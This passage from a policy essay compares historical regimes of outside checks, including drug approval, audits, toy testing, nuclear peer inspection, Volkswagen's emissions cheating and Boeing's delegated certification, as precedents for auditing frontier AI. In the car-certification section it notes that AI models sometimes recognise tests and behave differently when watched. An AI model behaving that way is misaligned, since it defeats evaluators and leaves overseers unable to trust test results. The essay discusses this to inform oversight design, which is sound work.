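A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years before the deaths led lawmakers to pass it in 1938. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But a company could start selling if the FDA did nothing within 60 days, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

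The thalidomide disaster tested this system. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere prescribed the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had used the 1938 law to refuse approval because the company's safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. But the company had already given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA links it to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what amounted to an unregulated trial.

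Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in October 1962 with amendments that grew out of hearings Senator Estes Kefauver had opened in 1959, because he thought drugs cost too much and that advertisements for them misled patients. The final law required the FDA's approval before a drug went on sale, proof from well-controlled studies that it worked, informed consent from people in trials, and regular factory inspections. The disaster created enough support to pass a broader reform than it had shown to be necessary. For example, requiring proof that a drug worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

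Drug regulation, a popular model for AI regulation, combines company testing with outside review. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states that the company tests the drug and sends in the evidence, and that the agency's drug centre does not test drugs itself. The centre's physicians, statisticians and chemists review the data, and the agency can refuse approval. Reviewers generally expect two well-designed trials, so that a drug doesn't pass because of luck or bias in one.

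A second trial makes a useless drug much less likely to pass by luck. If its chance of passing one trial is 1 in 40, its chance of passing two is 1 in 1,600. But if the company could run ten trials and submit only the best two, the chance would be back to about 1 in 40. American drug companies can't easily do this, because they have to notify the FDA before they try a new drug on people, so the agency generally knows how many trials there were. Readers of an AI company's system card have no similar way to know how many tests the company ran.

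The clearest evidence that the system works is that thalidomide caused birth defects in 17 babies in the United States, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide, though this difference depended on one careful reviewer's refusal to approve the drug. The 1962 law also made the FDA check whether drugs it had approved only for safety actually worked. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed more than 3,400 of them under contract, with thirty expert panels rating the evidence over three years. Acting on the ratings took much longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, nearly 64 years after the law. A few cases are still open, and the drugs involved can stay on sale until they are decided. Economists have also argued since the 1970s that the 1962 rules kept useful drugs from patients by making them slower and more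 expensive to develop, a harm that is harder to see than a poisoning.

### Company accounts

Most American companies with publicly traded shares were paying for outside audits before any general federal law required them. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) searched decades of annual reports from 1,528 companies and found that the share with an auditor rose from under 30% in 1900 to about 80% in 1933. Some of the pressure came from the New York Stock Exchange, which from April 1932 asked companies applying for a listing to commit to annual audits. The rise in auditing is roughly what the theory of unravelling predicts. Companies wanted investors' money, an audit gave investors some assurance about the accounts, and going without one looked worse as more companies had them.

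The crash of October 1929 discredited the whole market. The Transparency Policy Project reports that shares on the New York exchange had lost 83% of their value by 1932, and that congressional hearings revealed inflated earnings and insider trading. Most companies on the exchange already had auditors, so a lack of audits can't have been the main cause.

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies issuing new securities to provide audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended the requirement to listed companies' annual reports and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce it. An early version of the 1933 bill would have used government auditors. Congress chose private auditors instead, largely because of one witness, Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants. He told a Senate committee that public accountants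 were better equipped for the job than the average government agency, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*.

The senators did not question Carter very hard. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, found in the record that he had to tell them twice that 85% of companies on the New York exchange already had independent audits. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience." The chairman told him they would like to get through with the subject. Congress made auditors liable to investors for negligence but specified almost nothing about what an audit had to include.

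The accounting profession was slow to require basic checks. In 1939, five years after audits became compulsory, the SEC investigated the audit of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose accounts included inventory that did not exist. It found that auditors were generally advised to inspect a client's inventory and write to its debtors, but the profession did not require either. The SEC had the power to set auditing standards from the start but mostly left them to the profession. Congress created a dedicated regulator for auditors only in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

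Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the new law raised the share of companies with audits by at most eight percentage points. They compared companies that the law forced to hire an auditor with those that already had one, and found no significant change in market value or in how easily the shares traded. The law may have raised trust in every company at once, which this comparison would miss. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because shares outside the regulated exchanges followed similar trends.

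Binz and Graham looked at the 1934 Act as a whole and found more benefit. Companies' earnings reports became more informative after it, especially those of companies that had previously withheld information. The two findings are compatible, because the Act made companies publish more as well as have it checked. For companies that had withheld information, the requirement to publish may have mattered more than the audit.

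### Children's products

Lead can damage a child's brain, and parents can't see it in paint. American law had restricted lead in toy paint since the 1970s, but before 2008 it did not require an outside laboratory to test the toys. Toy companies relied on their own checks and on assurances from suppliers, many of them in China. In 2007, RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys because of lead paint, and Mattel recalled well over a million toys for the same reason.

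Most of the toys Mattel recalled that year had another fault. Their small, powerful magnets could come loose and injure a child who swallowed them. The factories had made these toys correctly, but Mattel's design was wrong. A laboratory testing only for lead would have passed them.

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008 addressed both problems. It cut the lead allowed in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and made the industry's voluntary toy standard, which covers magnets, compulsory. Manufacturers of products for children aged 12 or under must have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The manufacturer or importer then issues a certificate based on the results.

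The company usually chooses and pays the laboratory. It can even use its own if the commission is satisfied that the rest of the business can't influence the results, and Mattel's laboratories qualified in 2009. Toy testing is therefore less independent than it first appears, although a fixed limit of 90 parts per million leaves a laboratory little room to interpret results generously.

Testing was hardest on the smallest firms, because a test costs the same however many toys a company makes. A $500 test would add $5 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 100, but only half a cent in a batch of 100,000. In 2011 Congress excused very small manufacturers from some of the outside tests, though not from the one for lead paint.

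Toy recalls for lead became much rarer in the years after the law. The law probably helped, but large toy companies had already tightened their checks after the embarrassment of 2007, and the number of recalls also depends on how hard the regulator looks.

### Food

Some American meat plants had federal inspectors well before 1906. Congress had set up inspection in the 1890s, mainly to help exporters win back European buyers whose governments had banned American pork. Much of the meat sold in the United States was not federally inspected.

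Upton Sinclair described filthy Chicago packing plants in his novel *The Jungle*, and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. On 30 June 1906 Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act, which put government inspectors in slaughterhouses to examine animals before and after killing. He signed the Pure Food and Drug Act the same day, and later accounts tend to confuse the two. Forum AI, for example, credits the Pure Food and Drug Act in its account of the meatpackers. Congress argued over who should pay for the inspections and decided that taxpayers should.

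The Pure Food and Drug Act was a looser arrangement that did not require products to be approved before sale. Its main champion, the government chemist Harvey Wiley, had fed volunteers meals containing preservatives to study the effects. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024) recounts how he used the publicity to press Congress for a law. Junod's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) says Wiley expected his chemists to find bad products by testing them, and offenders to change their practices once someone explained the problem. The FDA later used the Act to seize Massengill's elixir for its misleading label.

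Nobody can say precisely how many illnesses the 1906 laws prevented, because records of food poisoning from the time are poor and refrigeration and pasteurisation were spreading too. The commercial effect is easier to see. A government stamp reassured buyers at home and abroad, which is one reason the largest packers came to accept inspection.

China's 2008 milk scandal showed how careful producers can suffer when buyers have no certification they trust. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. About 300,000 children fell ill and six died. Sanlu, the dairy at the centre of the scandal, had been officially exempt from routine government inspection. The authorities tested other companies' infant formula and found melamine at 22 producers in all.

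Exports fell steeply at both guilty and innocent dairies. Dairies that had passed the government's tests did no better abroad than untested ones, because foreign buyers no longer trusted the tester. Many Chinese parents bought imported formula for years afterwards, and in 2013 Hong Kong limited travellers leaving the city to two tins each. China abolished the exemptions and passed a new food safety law in 2009, but legislation could not restore trust. A careful AI company faces a similar danger from careless rivals, and a check introduced after a scandal may come too late to protect it.

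### The forms a compulsory check can take

"Compulsory outside checks" covers several quite different arrangements:

| Case | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1852 | Government inspector | The inspector | The government, which charges owners a fee |
| Meat, 1906 | Government inspector | The inspector | The government |
| Medicines, 1962 | The company | The FDA | The company |
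| Children's products, 2008 | A laboratory the regulator accepts | The company certifies, based on the laboratory's results | The company |
| Company accounts, 1933–34 | Private auditor | The auditor gives an opinion | The company |

If AI were regulated like medicines, a government agency could block a release, but AI companies could still do nearly all the testing. Under rules like those for toys, private laboratories would test AI against a fixed limit. In either case, who sets the standard matters as much as who does the test. For example, a private laboratory that measures lead against a legal limit has less discretion than a government inspector whose only legal instruction is to make sure a boat is sound.

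Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, an arrangement most like the one for company accounts. One reason they give, as Colonel Carter did, is that governments may lack the expertise to do the work themselves. They trust auditors' consciences less than Carter did, and recommend urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### How far the pattern holds

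*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the idea that regulation follows disaster a commonplace among scholars. In the usual version, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes politicians to act. The FDA says in its account of the 1938 law that it was neither the first nor the last public health bill Congress passed only after a disaster.

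But in nearly every case, somebody had drafted the reform before the disaster. The drug bill had been pending for five years before Massengill's elixir. Congressmen had introduced securities bills in 1919, 1920 and 1922, and all had failed. The disasters seem to have mostly helped existing proposals overcome opposition, which also helps explain why the laws did not always fit the events that prompted them.

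Many disasters led to weak checks or none. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, the House did not pass a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid for research, but the inspection bill that followed did not pass. Congress passed a law only after the *Moselle* disaster, and that law didn't work. Even the 1852 Act left out ferries and tugs, whose boilers could also burst, and boilers in American factories kept exploding for decades without any federal inspection.

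Some industries had disasters but never got a general requirement for outside checks. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, Congress made American chemical plants disclose the hazardous substances they stored and released, but it did not require independent safety audits. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Congress held a hearing, but software companies still didn't have to submit their updates to an outside tester.

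Compulsory checks in American aviation owed much to pressure from the industry itself, rather than to one decisive disaster. In the early 1920s, anyone in most of the United States could build an aircraft and sell rides in it, and crashes were common. Industry leaders wanted federal rules because they believed that passengers, investors and insurers would stay away until somebody vouched for the planes and pilots. Outside checks would also help manufacturers of good aircraft prove their quality to buyers. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce the job of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

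Studying only the industries that ended up with compulsory checks makes disasters seem more likely to lead to regulation than they are. As a made-up example, suppose that 60 industries out of 100 have a serious disaster and 15 of those then get compulsory checks, as do four of the other 40. Somebody who studied only the 19 regulated industries would find that 79% of them had first had a disaster, and might conclude that disasters nearly always lead to regulation. But only 25% of the industries that had a disaster got compulsory checks, compared with 10% of the rest. Steamboats, medicines and meat are famous examples partly because laws followed, so they can show how disasters lead to compulsory checks but not how often.

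Brundage's premise that other industries in AI's position ended up with compulsory outside checks is therefore too strong. Several did, often after a disaster, but others did not. The cases are more useful as a guide to what makes a law requiring such checks likely and what makes it work.

### Which conditions AI shares

Buyers in all five cases could not judge the hidden risk for themselves, and neither can buyers of AI.

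Most of the laws also grew out of an existing proposal and had some support from the businesses involved. Western steamboat owners wanted a better inspection system in 1852, and accountants stood to gain from compulsory audits. AI has many proposals, from the companies' own safety frameworks to the European code, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors. So far, the companies mostly support checks that carry no penalty.

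AI has not had an equivalent of the *Moselle* or the elixir, a disaster that killed many people and that the public blamed squarely on one company's failure to test its model. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed people but did limited damage. Judging by the steamboat figures, such events could become more frequent even if each model gets safer, because people use AI so much more. Public pressure for a law could therefore grow while the technology improves.

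The biggest difference between AI and the successful cases is that the available tests for AI are worse. An inspector could pump water into a boiler and see whether it held. A laboratory can measure lead. Ballentine writes that a few simple experiments on animals would have shown that Massengill's elixir was toxic. No test can show as decisively whether a model would help someone plan an epidemic or would misbehave when unobserved. Some claims about AI are easier to check, such as whether a company's filters were switched on, and an inspector could start with those.

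An AI company can also change its model within weeks, whereas a boiler stayed much the same for months after it was certified. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, so a check on the finished product would have come too late. The inspectors inside meat plants and the factory inspections in the 1962 drug law are closer precedents for that problem, because they covered how a company worked as well as what it sold.

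Congress made audits of company accounts compulsory in 1933 and 1934, before the profession had agreed on what an audit had to include. Lawmakers could likewise require AI audits before standards exist. An early law could have the same weakness, however, because companies could all produce signed reports without most readers knowing what the auditors had done.

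## Industries that certify or police themselves

An independent laboratory has probably tested the toaster in any American kitchen, although no general federal law requires it. Nuclear operators inspect one another, and car makers certify their own cars. Some such arrangements have worked for decades and others have failed badly, so AI companies could face something between today's self-regulation and a government inspector in every AI lab.

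### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

When Chicago lit its world's fair with electricity in 1893, fire insurers worried about the wiring. They brought in William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, and in 1894 he opened, with their support, the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

A manufacturer pays UL to test a sample against a published standard. If the sample passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on the product, and UL's inspectors visit the factory unannounced to check that the product still matches the sample. Although manufacturers pay for the tests, UL originally answered to insurers, who would lose money if it was too lenient. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings worth $5,000 each, and certified wiring cuts the yearly chance of an electrical fire from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. The insurer then pays for 25 fires a year instead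 of 50, saving $125,000, so it can afford to give a discount to owners who use certified wiring.

Large retailers added to the pressure by refusing to stock uncertified appliances. Many local electrical codes also call for certified equipment, and federal rules require it for much of the electrical equipment in workplaces. UL is good evidence that private certification can start without a legal duty, but it might not have spread so far if the law had never required it.

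Certification also needs a standard, and a new product may not have one. In 2015, cheap hoverboards began catching fire in people's homes, and retailers including Amazon stopped selling many of them. UL published a standard for hoverboard electrical systems early in 2016, and that July the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 501,000 boards. UL could write the standard that quickly because engineers already knew how batteries catch fire.

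AI insurers have a harder job than fire insurers had. They can learn from experience what it costs when a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price, but they have no record of losses from engineered epidemics. Most victims of such an epidemic would also not be policyholders. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to government to carry explicit cover for those risks. That might give insurers a reason to demand tests.

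### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey stricter government ones, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. The operators feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country, and the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from that shared risk.

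INPO's inspections are demanding. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) studied them as a possible model for offshore drilling. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The work took five to six weeks, including two at the plant.

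INPO then grades the plant and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. If the utility doesn't respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The operators' collective insurer can read the inspection reports, and Ellis, INPO's president at the time, later listed insurance rates among the pressures that make the system work. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

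By INPO's own figures, the plants improved a great deal. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the power it could have produced running constantly at full capacity, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. The government had also tightened its rules over the same period. Safer operation saved the plants money too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI company usually can't expect a similar saving from delaying a release to run more tests.

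Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Austin, 1988). INPO found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade. In late 1986 it saw some improvement and raised the grade by one step. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room.

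The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, had identified the underlying problem at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company fix it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the plant, but it learned how the operators were behaving from General Electric contract engineers there, who had already tried telling the company's managers. Oversight of the plant required the industry's inspectors, a regulator with legal power, and insiders willing to talk.

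Private inspection can also tempt a regulator to do less. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own, although the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO did something similar. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, are not public, so the public might not have learned of those problems. Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC's chair defended a plan for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

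Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI labs are few, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. But INPO's members were mostly regulated utilities that did not compete for one another's customers, so letting in another utility's engineers carried little competitive risk. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see the training methods that the two companies compete on. Oil & Gas Journal raised similar doubts about copying INPO for offshore drilling, where companies worry about trade secrets and about competition law when rivals act together. Inspectors from an independent body would avoid some of these problems, but the labs would lose a benefit of INPO's approach, in which engineers learned from each other's plants.

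### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. Its reputation suffered after the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

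For example, the codes required companies to have a programme for reducing waste but set no target for how much to cut. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had not yet expelled any for breaking the codes.

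King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and calculated how much a plant of its size and type would normally emit. Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members then reduced their emissions relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that had nothing to do with the programme.

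Membership was voluntary, so members and non-members may have differed in other ways that affected their pollution. To try to account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used factors that made a company likely to join but would not directly change a particular plant's emissions. In an earlier draft, they gave the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without otherwise affecting it. Using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this increase was equivalent to nearly four years of the average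 decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that pressure over one plant doesn't affect how the company runs its other plants, except through membership.

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. Its main estimate was that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave only 0.66 per 100. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Membership probably did more for accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, sharing good practice should do more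 to stop a model deleting customers' files than to stop it helping someone make a weapon.

Critics had long wanted outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that campaigners asked 192 member plants nine questions in 1992 about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to give the information. From 2005, members had to have a third party certify their management systems and renew the certificate every three years.

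Two studies found no statistically discernible effect from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but they are evidence against the idea that hiring an outsider is enough. The certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company with an excellent system for setting its own targets can still set low ones.

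Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors. These auditors could likewise find every procedure in a safety framework in place without learning whether the models are safe.

Researchers could discover all this about chemicals only because of the disclosure law that followed Bhopal. Nobody could yet do the same study for AI, because labs don't have to report their test results in a common form and there is no agreed unit of measurement comparable to pounds of toxic waste.

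### Car makers' own certificates

Since the 1960s, American car makers have certified their own cars under federal law. The government sets safety standards, such as how well a car must protect its occupants in a crash. The manufacturer declares that each car meets them and doesn't need approval before selling it. The regulator buys some cars from dealers, has them tested, and can order recalls and impose fines.

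Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Seat-belt laws, safer roads and less drunk driving account for part of that drop, but self-certification has clearly not prevented large improvements. It works best where a standard specifies a test that any laboratory can repeat, and does less about dangers the standards don't cover. General Motors certified millions of cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting power to the airbags. Some of its engineers knew about the switch for roughly a decade before the 2014 recall, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

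Emissions rules are stricter, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify a model before it goes on sale. But the EPA relied mostly on tests that the manufacturers ran themselves, and Volkswagen exploited this by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars controlled their pollution properly during the test but mostly failed to do so on the road.

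Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hoped to show European regulators that diesels could be clean on American roads, and gave West Virginia University a grant of well under $100,000 to test this. In 2013, researchers there fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them around California. The two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

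Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix them. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. The company pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, two of its employees went to prison there, and the scandal cost it more than $30 billion.

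AI models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, although nobody has to program them to. The remedy for cars was to test them in conditions the software did not recognise as a test, and the West Virginia team needed no permission from Volkswagen to do so. Outsiders can do some of this with AI by giving a released model realistic work and watching what it does. But they can't get access to the version that a lab's own staff use, or one without safeguards, and the company can close a tester's account. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

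### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner but has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve work on its behalf. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill praised this arrangement in *Changing Business as Usual* as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". The accident record seemed to support that view. The United States had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and 4 or 5 by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much, so the rate per flight fell by more than 95%.

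In October 2018, seven years after the commission's praise, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS roughly four times as powerful without clearly telling the FAA engineers who assessed its safety. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

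By late 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans, the documents that set out how the maker will show that each part meets the rules. Since 2009, Boeing had also chosen which of its employees acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 survey of these employees, later published by a House of Representatives investigation, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure caused the MCAS mistakes, but Boeing had this warning two years before the first crash.

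Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now assign its own advisers to the people who act for it and approve each of those people, and managers who interfere with these people's work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and the FAA must itself examine new kinds of safety-critical design before it delegates their review. In 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganised system was better but still left room for retaliation, for instance through decisions about pay.

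In-house checking can work when the checkers have real power. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. In 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Within 54 days the Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and it has never lost a submarine certified under that programme. *Changing Business as Usual* explains that the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a third group enforces the safety rules. Waiting for the checkers is much easier for the Navy because it has no competitor launching submarines every few months.

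AI companies have less separation than this. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive shares the final decision on releases. The embedded assessors now entering the labs have one advantage over Boeing's engineers, which is that an outside organisation decides their pay and promotion. But Boeing's engineers acted for an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while the assessors can only report what they find.

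### Europe's two routes to a safety mark

The European Union combines self-certification with outside checks. Toys, machines and many other products must carry the letters CE, which are the maker's declaration that the product meets European law. For most low-risk products, the maker assesses the product itself. Riskier ones, such as pacemakers, need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved for the job. The maker chooses the notified body and pays for its assessment.

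Under European rules, a toy maker may assess its own toy if official European standards cover all the relevant dangers. If they don't, the toy must go to an independent assessor, called a notified body, because the maker would otherwise both design the test and judge the result. By that reasoning, frontier AI is a poor candidate for self-certification because it has few settled standards, while ordinary software that does a narrow, well-understood job is a better one.

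Notified bodies can miss a determined fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers, as UL had long done for electrical goods.

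### Conditions for workable self-regulation

The cases differ most in four respects.

| Case | Does one failure hurt the others? | Regulator in reserve | Can outsiders test? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Insurers share the losses | Local codes, workplace rules | Yes | Insurers and shops reject the product |
| INPO | Strongly | The NRC | Peers and the NRC, but not the public | Pressure on executives, dearer insurance, closure |
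| Responsible Care before 2005 | Partly | None enforcing the codes | Only through emissions data | Expulsion, never used in its first decade |
| Car safety | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Recalls and fines |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Weakly | Yes, but it delegated most of the work | Hardly at all before the crashes | Mostly after the crashes |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | No federal regulator; new laws in the EU and some states | Released models, rarely without safeguards | Mostly reputation; fines under new laws |

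A large enough fine can deter violations when concern for a shared reputation is too weak to do so. Suppose six labs would each lose $1 billion if any of them caused a disaster, and skipping some tests saves one lab $10 million but raises the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. That lab's own expected loss is $5 million, so it comes out ahead by skipping the tests. The other five have a combined expected loss of $25 million, so they have good reason to impose a fine, which must exceed $5 million to change the lab's decision. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine must exceed $20 million. Weaker inspection requires a higher penalty, and Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor a credible penalty.

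A shared reputation can lead companies to improve their image instead of their conduct. King and Lenox note that fishermen who overfish a common stock soon catch less, whatever the public thinks of them. The chemical companies, by contrast, were protecting their public image, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution. AI companies are in much the same position as the chemical companies until an accident harms them directly.

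The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes closest to a model for frontier AI, though it depended on a regulator that could close a plant. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* finds more broadly that effective programmes usually face an outside threat, from government or campaigners, and have someone impartial checking compliance. AI has the beginnings of both, but no American agency can yet shut down a lab as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

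An industry body also has trouble with companies that don't join. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some said it was too early to commit. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, and a former NRC official told him that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape. Membership is voluntary, so INPO can only try to persuade them. A group of careful AI labs would have the same difficulty with a careless start-up or a foreign competitor.

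## What makes an outside check reliable

Responsible Care's members eventually had to hire outside certifiers, but this had no measurable effect on their pollution or accidents, probably because the certifiers looked at the wrong things. An outside check can also fail if the company picks its auditor, pays the fee and can hire another one next year, because the auditor then has good reason to please the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when an auditor no longer has that reason.

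### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

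The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable, even though the system had sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking them all.

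The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers found to be subject to these private audits. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
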